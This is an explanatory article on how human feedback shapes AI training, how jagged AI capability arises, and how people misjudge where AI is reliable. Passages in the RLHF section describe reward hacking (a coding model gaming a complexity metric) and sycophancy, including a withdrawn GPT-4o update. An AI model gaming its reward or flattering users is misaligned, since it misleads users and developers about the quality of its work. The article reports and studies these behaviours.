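# Feedback loops between human judgement and AI behaviour

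## The parts of the loop: training, use and feedback

People who use an AI system decide what to give it, how closely to check its work and whether they like the result. Developers train the next version partly on those reactions, and the people who use that version have habits that the previous one helped to form. This is a feedback loop between human judgement and AI behaviour. Social-media feeds have worked this way for years, and large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do too.

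A hypothetical example shows one turn of the loop. A bookkeeper asks an assistant for spreadsheet formulas. She checks the first ten by hand, finds them all correct and reasonably stops checking. The eleventh leaves out refunds, but the total looks plausible and the explanation is clear, so she clicks the thumbs-up. The wrong formula then enters the training data marked as a good answer. One click among millions changes almost nothing, but if thousands of people miss the same kind of error for the same reason, training may make that error more common.

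### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models as training data.

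A pretrained network contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that was asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, along with scraps of web pages. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

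This further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects requests with good answers written by people or existing models, then trains the network to produce similar answers. According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT first appeared used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, a later recipe whose details are public, uses about a million, most of them machine-written.

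Examples only go so far, because many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise than to write down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from recognition. The model writes two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better. From many such picks the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

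P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives about 73% and a gap of two about 88%. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can. Then the main model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the main model's weights towards whatever scored well. No person need read these answers. The algorithm tries to maximise

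average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities for different outputs have moved since this stage began. The developer chooses β. A large value keeps the model close to its starting behaviour and a small one lets it travel a long way in search of a higher score. Optimisation pressure is the name for how strongly training pushes a model towards high-scoring outputs and away from that starting behaviour.

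A reward model learns what people approved, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that approval and quality can differ. Where they differ, training can raise the score without improving the answer. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that does not achieve what the designers wanted the score to measure. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give a small example from programming, in which a model learns to split code into artificially tiny functions because a measure of complexity rewards them.

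Sycophancy means affirming what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Sycophancy is also a kind of reward hacking when agreement earns a higher score and the developer wanted the score to track helpfulness.

The remaining stage replaces the reward model with a program that checks results, on tasks such as sums with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model attempts many such tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to passes. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this the new major training stage of 2025. People still choose the tasks and write the checkers, but an answer's score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it. So the feedback loop is strongest for work that no program can mark, such as advice, explanation and most writing.

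In practice, developers repeat these stages over many rounds and use other AI models to make some of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine preference data in the latest models is not public.

### Where human judgement enters

The oldest channel is annotators, people whom a developer or its contractor pays to compare or score outputs, usually under written instructions. Their ratings are called annotator feedback. Their tasks vary. At Meta, which builds chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, some annotators read a finished conversation and judge the last reply, while others chat with the character themselves and judge each turn. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who rank pairs of replies, answer set questions (such as whether the model refused for no good reason) and rewrite bad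 replies. Lambert points out that annotators may prefer one answer to another when both are wrong.

Users give some of their feedback explicitly, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or, occasionally, by choosing between two answers when asked. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic may also train on rated conversations, which it stores for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, so the ratings it trains on come largely from individual consumers. Few users give any explicit feedback; *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3%.

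Because clicks are scarce, developers are interested in implied feedback, which they infer from users' ordinary behaviour. Jackson and colleagues, who work on Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, track signals such as whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Meta's team tried predicting whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes.

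A user's correction provides even more information. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the corrected text as an example to imitate and the amount of correction as a penalty on the original. The corrected version can also be treated as preferred to the original in a comparison. All of these interpretations assume something about the user's motive, since a person may keep an edit because it is right or because they never looked at it.

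An A/B test gives two versions of a model to two randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that before a launch the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Even if the test changes no weights, its results can determine which version the developer keeps. A developer who keeps the better-liked version over many rounds is selecting for whatever users like.

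Public voting sites select in a similar way. Arena shows visitors answers from two models and asks which is better. Developers may also submit unreleased models under anonymous labels, including several variants at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* usually requires at least 1,000 votes for a stable rating, unless the developer withdraws the model earlier. Arena then gives the developer the results privately, along with conversation data to help improve the model.

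The developer's own decisions shape every other channel. Staff write the principles a model should follow, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. They choose which conversations to use for training. Meta's team, for example, limited each character to 3% of the training conversations, however popular it was. Staff also decide how much correctness, safety and users' liking count towards the final score. Some decisions rest on taste. At OpenAI, experienced staff talk to each new model before launch and report whether it feels right, a practice the company calls "vibe checks".

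### How annotators and users differ

Annotators are paid to judge, so an employer can train them, inspect their work and dismiss the careless. But judging carefully is tiring, and annotators who are paid a fixed amount per example earn more per hour by hurrying. Hurried work is hard to detect because a preference often has no true answer to compare it with. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore study checks by experts, checks on whether an annotator's choices are consistent, and bonuses that depend on the outcome.

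Users get nothing for rating carefully, and nobody checks their ratings, but they have a stake in the task. For example, someone who needs a program to run tomorrow has a reason to notice if it fails.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, put carelessness into a formula. Suppose a share p of all people would prefer answer A. A user with attentiveness η, somewhere between 0 and 1, picks A with probability

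1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

If p is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks A 80% of the time, and one with η of 0.25 does so 57.5% of the time. Carelessness weakens the measured preference for A but doesn't reverse it, so more ratings can make up for it. The bookkeeper, however, was misled by something that would mislead most people in her place, so p itself favours the wrong answer, and collecting more ratings only strengthens the reward model's error. Paid annotators can share a bias too. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who are asked to pick text that breaks no rules and come to favour evasive answers.

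Users know what they meant, what they have already tried and what the answer is for, while an annotator sees only a transcript, perhaps on a subject they have never studied. But users often ask because they do not know the answer, and they bring their own opinions to the question. Lambert raises the possibility that the person who writes a prompt should not rate the reply, as a guard against sycophancy. This separation is possible with annotators but not with a thumbs button, because the user who wrote the prompt also rates the reply.

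One part of the delay is the time from output to judgement. Annotators, and users who rate an answer straight away, judge it before it has had any consequences. It takes longer to see whether a user keeps an edit. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and they expect longer waits but clearer feedback as models take on bigger jobs. A tax error may surface a year later, when no one connects it with the conversation that caused it.

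The other part is the time it takes for a judgement to change the model. Lambert describes a purchase of annotator data that arrived in weekly batches over six weeks, with training still to follow. Cursor can turn its users' reactions into a new version of Composer in about five hours.

### Four links

The whole loop comes down to four links, each of which can be strong or weak on its own.

1. **Performance shapes beliefs.** People form an expectation of a system from what they have seen it do. Calibration is the agreement between how reliable someone thinks the system is on a task and how reliable it is. Presentation matters here as well as performance. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, stress that an interface influences what users believe about a system while also collecting the data that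 will change it.
2. **Beliefs shape what people delegate and check.** Someone who trusts a system gives it more and inspects less. Added up over all users, these choices produce the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks people actually give a system, which may look quite unlike the mix in a test.
3. **Use produces feedback.** A task that nobody delegates yields no ratings, and an error that nobody notices yields no complaint. The second link therefore filters what the third can carry.
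4. **Feedback changes the model.** How much it does so depends on the channel, the weight the developer gives it and the optimisation pressure.

The first two links can operate within an afternoon without retraining, as they did for the bookkeeper, but the fourth can't operate until the developer acts.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop enlarges a deviation each time round. (The term is unrelated to reinforcement learning.) For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the loudspeaker plays the hum back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the hum becomes a howl. A balancing loop shrinks the deviation. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.

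With the same model and task, the four links can form either a balancing loop or a reinforcing one, depending on whether the error is visible to the user. If the bookkeeper had spotted the missing refunds, she would have clicked the thumbs-down, which supplies a training example against the mistake, and gone back to checking. That would have been a balancing loop. Because she missed them, she kept trusting the model, continued to check little, and gave approval that made the same mistake more likely next time.

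A reinforcing loop can also be good. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* describes a hoped-for loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose behaviour supplies more data for improving it. A balancing loop, meanwhile, can settle in the wrong place. A thermostat whose thermometer reads too high will keep a room steadily too cold, and will counteract the effect of opening a window or lighting a fire. In the loop between people and AI systems, human judgement provides much of the equivalent measurement.

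## Uneven capability: why AI systems fail close to where they succeed

Jagged capability is performance that varies sharply between tasks people expect to be equally hard. The bookkeeper's eleventh formula looked no harder than the first ten, so she had no reason to check that one in particular.

A user can mistake other kinds of failure for jagged capability. An assistant with low average skill might get six formulas in ten right whatever they were for, and she would soon learn to check them all. A language model also usually generates its words partly by chance, so the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. Sending each request twenty times and comparing the success rates would even out most of the luck. If formulas with refunds still failed far more often than others, the capability would be jagged.

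Human specialists are uneven too, but mostly in ways that other people can predict. People don't expect a tax lawyer to know how to set a broken arm, and a client whose lawyer has handled ten company returns well can reasonably expect the eleventh to go well.

### The experiment behind the phrase

People noticed that AI capabilities were uneven before the term "jaggedness" was used for it. In 1988, Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for perception, which people find effortless. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple sums.

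Gans (2026) credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was writing about jagged edges in 2024, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" appeared earlier, in a September 2023 working paper. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), there was then almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026.

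The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were and withheld a credit towards the annual bonus from the bottom 5%.

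About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 18 tasks, including brainstorming, market segmentation and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful output on such tasks from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI marked the answers out of ten. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 plus the prompting materials, an average gain of about 32% across the two AI groups.

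The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers and BCG designed the case so that a consultant would do well but GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would reach the wrong conclusion. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting materials. On average, access to the AI lowered the share who chose correctly by 19 percentage points.

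The consultants were free to reject GPT-4's answer. Those who had it also finished sooner, by 18% with GPT-4 alone and 30% with the prompting materials, which is consistent with their examining the case less closely. The materials had helped a little on the shoe task. They may have hurt on the brand case, although the evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is weak. Graders who had not seen the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, including the wrong ones.

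Dell'Acqua and colleagues show that one tool can help professionals a good deal on one assignment and hurt similar professionals on another that was meant to be about as complex. The second assignment is a single case built to defeat GPT-4, so it cannot show how common such cases are. The scores also come from people using GPT-4, so they combine the model's error with people's misplaced reliance on it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect better models to handle particular tasks that it could not.

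### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a mathematical account of what such holes do to the people who use a system. He pictures an AI system's knowledge as the pylons of a bridge. Between pylons the system has to guess, and the planks sag more over a longer span. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. A person walking across, however, spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

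0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the walker can only tolerate an average below 6 metres, the engineer's figure is falsely reassuring. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why a passenger who turns up at random tends to arrive during one of the longer gaps between buses.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number, and it wanders unpredictably along the line, so that answers to distant tasks tend to differ more than answers to close ones. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points. For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the next and reads off its guess. If the task is a distance a from the known point on its left and b from the one on its right, the expected squared error is

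ab / (a + b)

This is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two. Over a gap of length X it averages X/6.

If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap between them is 1/λ. A task placed at random on the line is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one. When the known points are also random, the gap around the task averages 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. The average error a user meets is a sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ).

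Users differ in how much error they can bear. In Gans's model each has a tolerance, q, which is the expected squared error at which using the AI is worth exactly as much as doing without it. It is high for a rough draft that the user can easily correct and low for a drug dose. Someone who cannot tell which tasks fall in the gaps must either use the AI for everything or not use it at all. Using it makes sense when

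q ≥ 1/(3λ)

With two known points per unit of length, the average error is 1/6. A user with a tolerance of 0.2 should therefore adopt the AI, and one with a tolerance of 0.1 should not. If the number of known points doubles, the average error falls to 1/12, which is low enough for both.

Gans represents scaling (larger models with more data and computing power) as this kind of increase in λ. Error falls on average and doesn't rise anywhere, but the gaps keep their relative sizes. With twice as many pylons, the bridge has spans of 1 metre and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Scores can therefore go up steadily while users keep running into failures that surprise them.

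A developer can do better by choosing where to build. In the model, the benefit of a new pylon grows with the square of the span it divides. Applied to each 10 metres of the bridge, the rule gives these results:

| Change | Resulting spans | Average span | Average a walker experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5 m | 6.8 m |
| Twice as many pylons | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 m | 3.4 m |
| One new pylon, middle of the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 m | 3.6 m |
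| One new pylon, middle of the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 m | 6.6 m |

One well-placed pylon helps the walker almost as much as two that follow the old pattern. But a tester who counted each span once would score the last two repairs equally, so a developer working towards that score would have no reason to choose the useful one.

### What users gain by seeing the gaps

A user who can see how reliable the AI is on the task at hand relies on it where the expected error is below q and does without it elsewhere. Access to the AI is therefore always worth something to this user, even when its average error is too high for blind use. When q equals 1/(3λ), for example, blind use brings no gain on average, but Gans's formulas imply that a user who sees local reliability would rely on the AI for about six tasks in ten and get about a third of the benefit of an AI that never erred.

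Most users have no such view and have to learn where a system is reliable by checking its answers. Gans models a diligent learner who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about. After an early phase, and after t checks in all, the greatest uncertainty the learner still has about any task is at most roughly

4 × N × γ / t

where N measures how noisy each check is and γ (gamma) is the most that t checks could reveal about reliability across all tasks. As t grows, so does γ, and it grows faster when tasks differ in more ways. For one rough kind of reliability map, halving the bound takes about four times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension, and about sixteen times as many if they vary along three. This would explain why people can quickly learn what to trust in a narrow routine with fixed templates and struggle with open-ended work.

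The formula guarantees that the diligent learner will do at least this well, but it does not rule out faster learning, so Gans overstates it by calling it a "speed limit on mastery".

Learning can also stop altogether. A user who finds a system unreliable on contracts may stop giving it contracts. If the next version handles them well, a user who only gives it tasks they already trust it with will not find out, unless its performance on a similar task suggests the improvement. In the model, even a large improvement does not benefit a user if it is too far from anything they try.

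This analysis rests on strong simplifications. It places tasks on a line, but real requests differ in countless ways. Gans argues that users would still meet the large gaps too often in more dimensions, though the exact formulas would change. The imagined AI is always right at its known points and makes the best possible guess between them. The assumption that tasks arrive evenly along the line may be the most doubtful, because people ask many ordinary questions that training covers well. Users who mostly asked such questions would find the AI more reliable than its developers expected.

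The claim that relative unevenness survives scaling also follows partly from the model's assumption that new points fall as randomly as the old ones did. Gans treats a developer's effort to fill the largest gaps as a separate investment, but real developers scale their systems and fill gaps at the same time. In the model, nothing users do changes the AI, so it covers how people respond to a jagged system but not how their responses alter that system.

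### Why the gaps are where they are

Part of the explanation is the training stage in which a program marks the model's attempts. In a 2025 post that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, Karpathy argued that models "spike" in capability near the subjects where such marking is possible. The AI researcher Jason Wei argued the same year that the easier a solution is to check, the easier it is to train AI to find one. A program can mark code but not career advice, and a reward model judges advice less reliably than a program marks code.

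This argument from verifiability explains differences between subjects better than differences between similar tasks. It can explain why a model is stronger at code than at advice, but not why the bookkeeper got ten good formulas and one bad one, since all eleven were equally easy to check. Checkable answers are also not enough to make a model good at a task. The visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test have definite answers, yet Morris and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on them, against a human average of 64%. A developer still has to decide to train on a subject and have suitable tasks to train with.

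Data coverage is uneven because people have written far more about some things than others. Gans's examples of thinly covered areas include specialised technical writing, companies' own document formats and minority languages. Coverage can also vary between similar tasks. Spreadsheet tutorials might contain thousands of plain monthly totals but only a few that deal with refunds. A developer who finds a gap like this can collect examples to fill it, give the existing examples more weight in training or let the model look up reference material.

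An experiment from October 2026 suggests that coverage only partly explains uneven capability. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a game in which the right answer is known for every position. Each round shows a board with four weights spread over five slots. The total in the first slot counts as low, middling or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a middling one leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board. To predict those odds, a network must classify the first slot's total and keep track of the switch. Tsiokos trained very small networks, with about 40,000 adjustable numbers each, on this prediction alone.

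In ordinary play, the networks' average error was less than one-thirtieth of the pass mark. Tsiokos then built test sequences, each with one low or high board followed by up to eight middling ones. On the worst of these, the networks' error was as large as if they had the switch in the wrong position. A later batch of three networks misread 58, 328 and 87 boards out of 24,435. Of those misread boards, 57, 289 and 87 had a first-slot total very close to the line between two categories, although such boards make up less than 4% of the total.

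Some follow-up experiments changed one thing at a time and kept the training data the same. Some networks had also learned to output the slot totals, mostly correctly, but the part that made the prediction did not receive them. When Tsiokos connected the two, misreadings fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks misread at most 2 boards when given exact totals as a separate on-off signal for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when given the same totals as plain numbers.

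Further training could also quickly destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that computed the totals perfectly and trained it further on the prediction alone. After one training step, it got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences right in three runs. Smaller steps did much less damage.

So these networks could hold the right information without using it in their answers, and training for one purpose could damage a skill that served another. Tsiokos examined 42 faulty predictions in detail and could not explain 19 of them. Nobody has yet shown that large language models, which are millions of times bigger, fail for the same reasons.

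### Is a calculator jagged?

Jaggedness means more than uneven ability. If it didn't, a pocket calculator would be an extreme case, because it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person but cannot write a sentence.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define jaggedness by comparison with people. Humans have uneven skills as well, so they count a system as smooth if its peaks and valleys match those of a human population. For each task they calculate

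z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

and cut off values beyond a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result does not swamp the rest. The set of z values is the system's jaggedness profile. Their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J. A system that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, has a J of zero.

A calculator would presumably score +3 on an arithmetic task and −3 on a writing task, so a list with one of each would give it a J of 3, the highest possible. On a list of arithmetic tasks alone, it could score +3 throughout and have a J of zero. The index therefore depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. Morris and colleagues discuss lists based on mental abilities, on practical skills and on the work people actually give to AI, and see drawbacks in each.

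For delegation, a system's abilities should be compared with what users expect of it. A calculator doesn't mislead people, whatever its J, because they don't take skill at multiplication as a sign of skill at writing. But a language model answers in fluent prose on nearly every subject, which encourages people to expect it to have the same spread of abilities as a person.

But jaggedness is only partly a matter of human expectations. A calculator that got 417 × 23 right and 418 × 23 wrong would be odd by any standard. Gans's model deals with this sort of unevenness, where error depends on how far a task lies from something the system knows. Somebody must still decide which tasks count as close together. To model how people learn, Gans uses the user's own sense of similarity. That seems right for studying delegation, since this sense leads the bookkeeper to trust the eleventh formula after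 ten good ones. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest comparing the capability profile that benchmarks show with the one that users perceive.

### Is the frontier getting smoother?

A worked example in the same paper gives some reason for optimism. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, giving it a J of 1.50. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, giving it a J of 0.91. The puzzle score rose more than the mathematics score, which narrowed the gap between them from about 3.0 standard deviations to about 1.8.

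Two tasks are very few, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. The tests also have maximum scores. The mathematics competition has 15 questions and the older model already averaged 13.2, so its successor had little room to pull further ahead, however much it had improved. Capping z values has a similar effect, because J is zero once a system passes the cap on every task, even if it is slightly superhuman at one and vastly superhuman at another.

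Better tools can fill particular holes. A language model that is poor at sums no longer has a problem with them once it can call a calculator. Extra computation at the time of answering may help more generally. Gans treats a "reasoning" mode as a second, imperfect source of evidence about the task. If the first source has an expected squared error of v and the second s, the combined error is

vs / (v + s)

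which never exceeds s. With s at 0.5, an error of 2 falls to 0.4, while an error of 0.1 only falls to about 0.08. The worst gaps shrink most, so the frontier does get smoother. This result depends on the assumption, however. If reasoning cut every error by the same proportion, the relative unevenness would stay as it was.

The product around a model can also add unevenness. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's safeguards automatically send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. The routing is for safety, but it means two similar questions from the same user may get answers of different quality.

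The strongest evidence of progress on practical work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, succeeded on 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because success depends on the quality of the whole project, these results suggest that gains have spread well beyond tasks that a program can grade.

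The same page gives scores from 49.1% on one coding test to 89.3% on a test of computer use. Because the tests differ in difficulty and the table has no human baseline, that spread doesn't measure jaggedness. The table does show that models differ in their relative strengths. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon trails Fable 5.2 on most of the tests they share but scores higher on business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A user who switches models may therefore have to relearn where the weak spots are.

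A higher success rate can make unevenness matter more for a while. When the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, a client could assume it would fail and be right 39 times out of 40. At 41.3%, assuming failure is wrong for about two projects in five, and assuming success is wrong for about three in five. The client now has much more to gain from knowing in advance which projects the agent can do, and the overall success rate does not show this.

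## Uneven judgement: where people can and cannot assess AI

A client who gives a freelance project to an AI agent judges the agent twice. The client predicts beforehand whether it will succeed and checks afterwards whether the finished work is good. People make each of these judgements well for some kinds of task and badly for others. "Jagged assessment" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for this sharp variation in accuracy between tasks.

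Predicting whether a model will answer correctly takes different knowledge from checking its answer. Hardly anyone could predict whether a model will solve a particular anagram, but anyone who can spell can check its answer in seconds. A patient may rightly expect a model to give good answers about a common illness and still be unable to spot the occasional bad one.

Suppose the bookkeeper notices 95% of the formulas that give absurd totals but only 30% of those that leave out a category such as refunds. Her overall accuracy would hide this gap. The gap isn't random noise, because she and many of her colleagues would miss the refunds again next week. It also isn't a uniform bias, such as overrating an assistant by ten percentage points on every task, which she could correct by subtracting ten. Nor is it a difference of taste, like preferring a brisk letter to a warm one, because a monthly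 total without refunds is wrong whatever she prefers.

### Predicting whether a model will succeed

People usually try a system on a few things and generalise from what they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants recruited online estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

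For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the extra information didn't change people's minds, so Vafa and colleagues steered the survey towards pairs where it was likely to. They trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would revise their views. Given one case where people did and one where they didn't, it ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the model being judged had answered correctly. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways.

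These generalisations affect how well a system does in use. An ordinary test gives each question x a fixed weight, p(x). If t(x) is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

fixed-test performance = Σ p(x) t(x)

In use, the weights depend on what people decide to ask, which depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write this deployment distribution for a model f as h(x|f), so

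human-deployed performance = Σ h(x|f) t(x)

One example compares two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The narrow model can do nothing else, while the broad one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the narrow model is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the broad one can do all mathematics. The weights below assume equal numbers of each kind of question.

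| Kind of question | Narrow model | Broad model | Weight in a fixed test | Weight in use, narrow model | Weight in use, broad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

On the fixed test, the narrow model scores 33% and the broad one scores 67%. In use, the narrow model scores 100% and the broad one still scores 67%, even though the broad model does at least as well as the narrow one on every question.

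This is a success rate per question asked, but a user may care about the total value of the answers instead. Suppose the user has one question of each kind. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c, and a question the user doesn't ask is worth 0. The user then gets 1 from the narrow model and 2 − c from the broad model. The broad model leaves the user worse off only if c is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

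Vafa and colleagues looked for the same reversal in eight real models, using their trained predictor in place of people's actual beliefs. A user who loses c times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should delegate only when the chance of success is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% if c is 1 and 99% if c is 99. At the 50% threshold, the predicted beliefs matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. At 99%, they matched it worst, with 0.379. The much weaker Alpaca had the highest score at that threshold, but it was only 0.392.

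At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The scoring also divides out the number of failures, so failing less often does not improve GPT-4's score. The result is good evidence that people could foresee GPT-4's failures no better than a weak model's, but it does little to show that they would be better off with the weak model.

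### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a simple account of how people generalise. People assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI too, a habit the two economists call human projection:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

With λ at 0, a person sees the AI's difficulties as they are. With λ at 1, the person sees only human difficulty.

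For their laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, overestimating it on the easiest and underestimating it on the hardest.

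A single result also changed their expectations in a way consistent with projection. A success raised them more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy for them, though difficulty made less difference after a failure.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux picked two types of problem. People succeeded on 78% of the first type and 23% of the second, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. With ten problems of each type, the best plan is to give the first type to people and the second to the AI, for an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI. Participants made 60 practice decisions and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. Even so, among those who had dealt with a named, humanlike assistant, 34% then chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best plan. Among those who had dealt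 with a plain "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated the answers equally useless, but some of the mistakes were ones a person might make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the humanlike mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Few went on to use the chatbot (3.3% and 1.3% respectively).

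Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as misguided, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But the participants had not seen Dewey's record, and with another chatbot a bizarre misunderstanding could be a real warning. The experiment shows that strange errors reduce trust more than ordinary ones do, though it is harder to establish whether they should.

People don't treat AI entirely as a person. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (2025), Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström showed 900 people identical records of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or dice. A better record raised expectations most for the human and least for the dice, with the AI in between.

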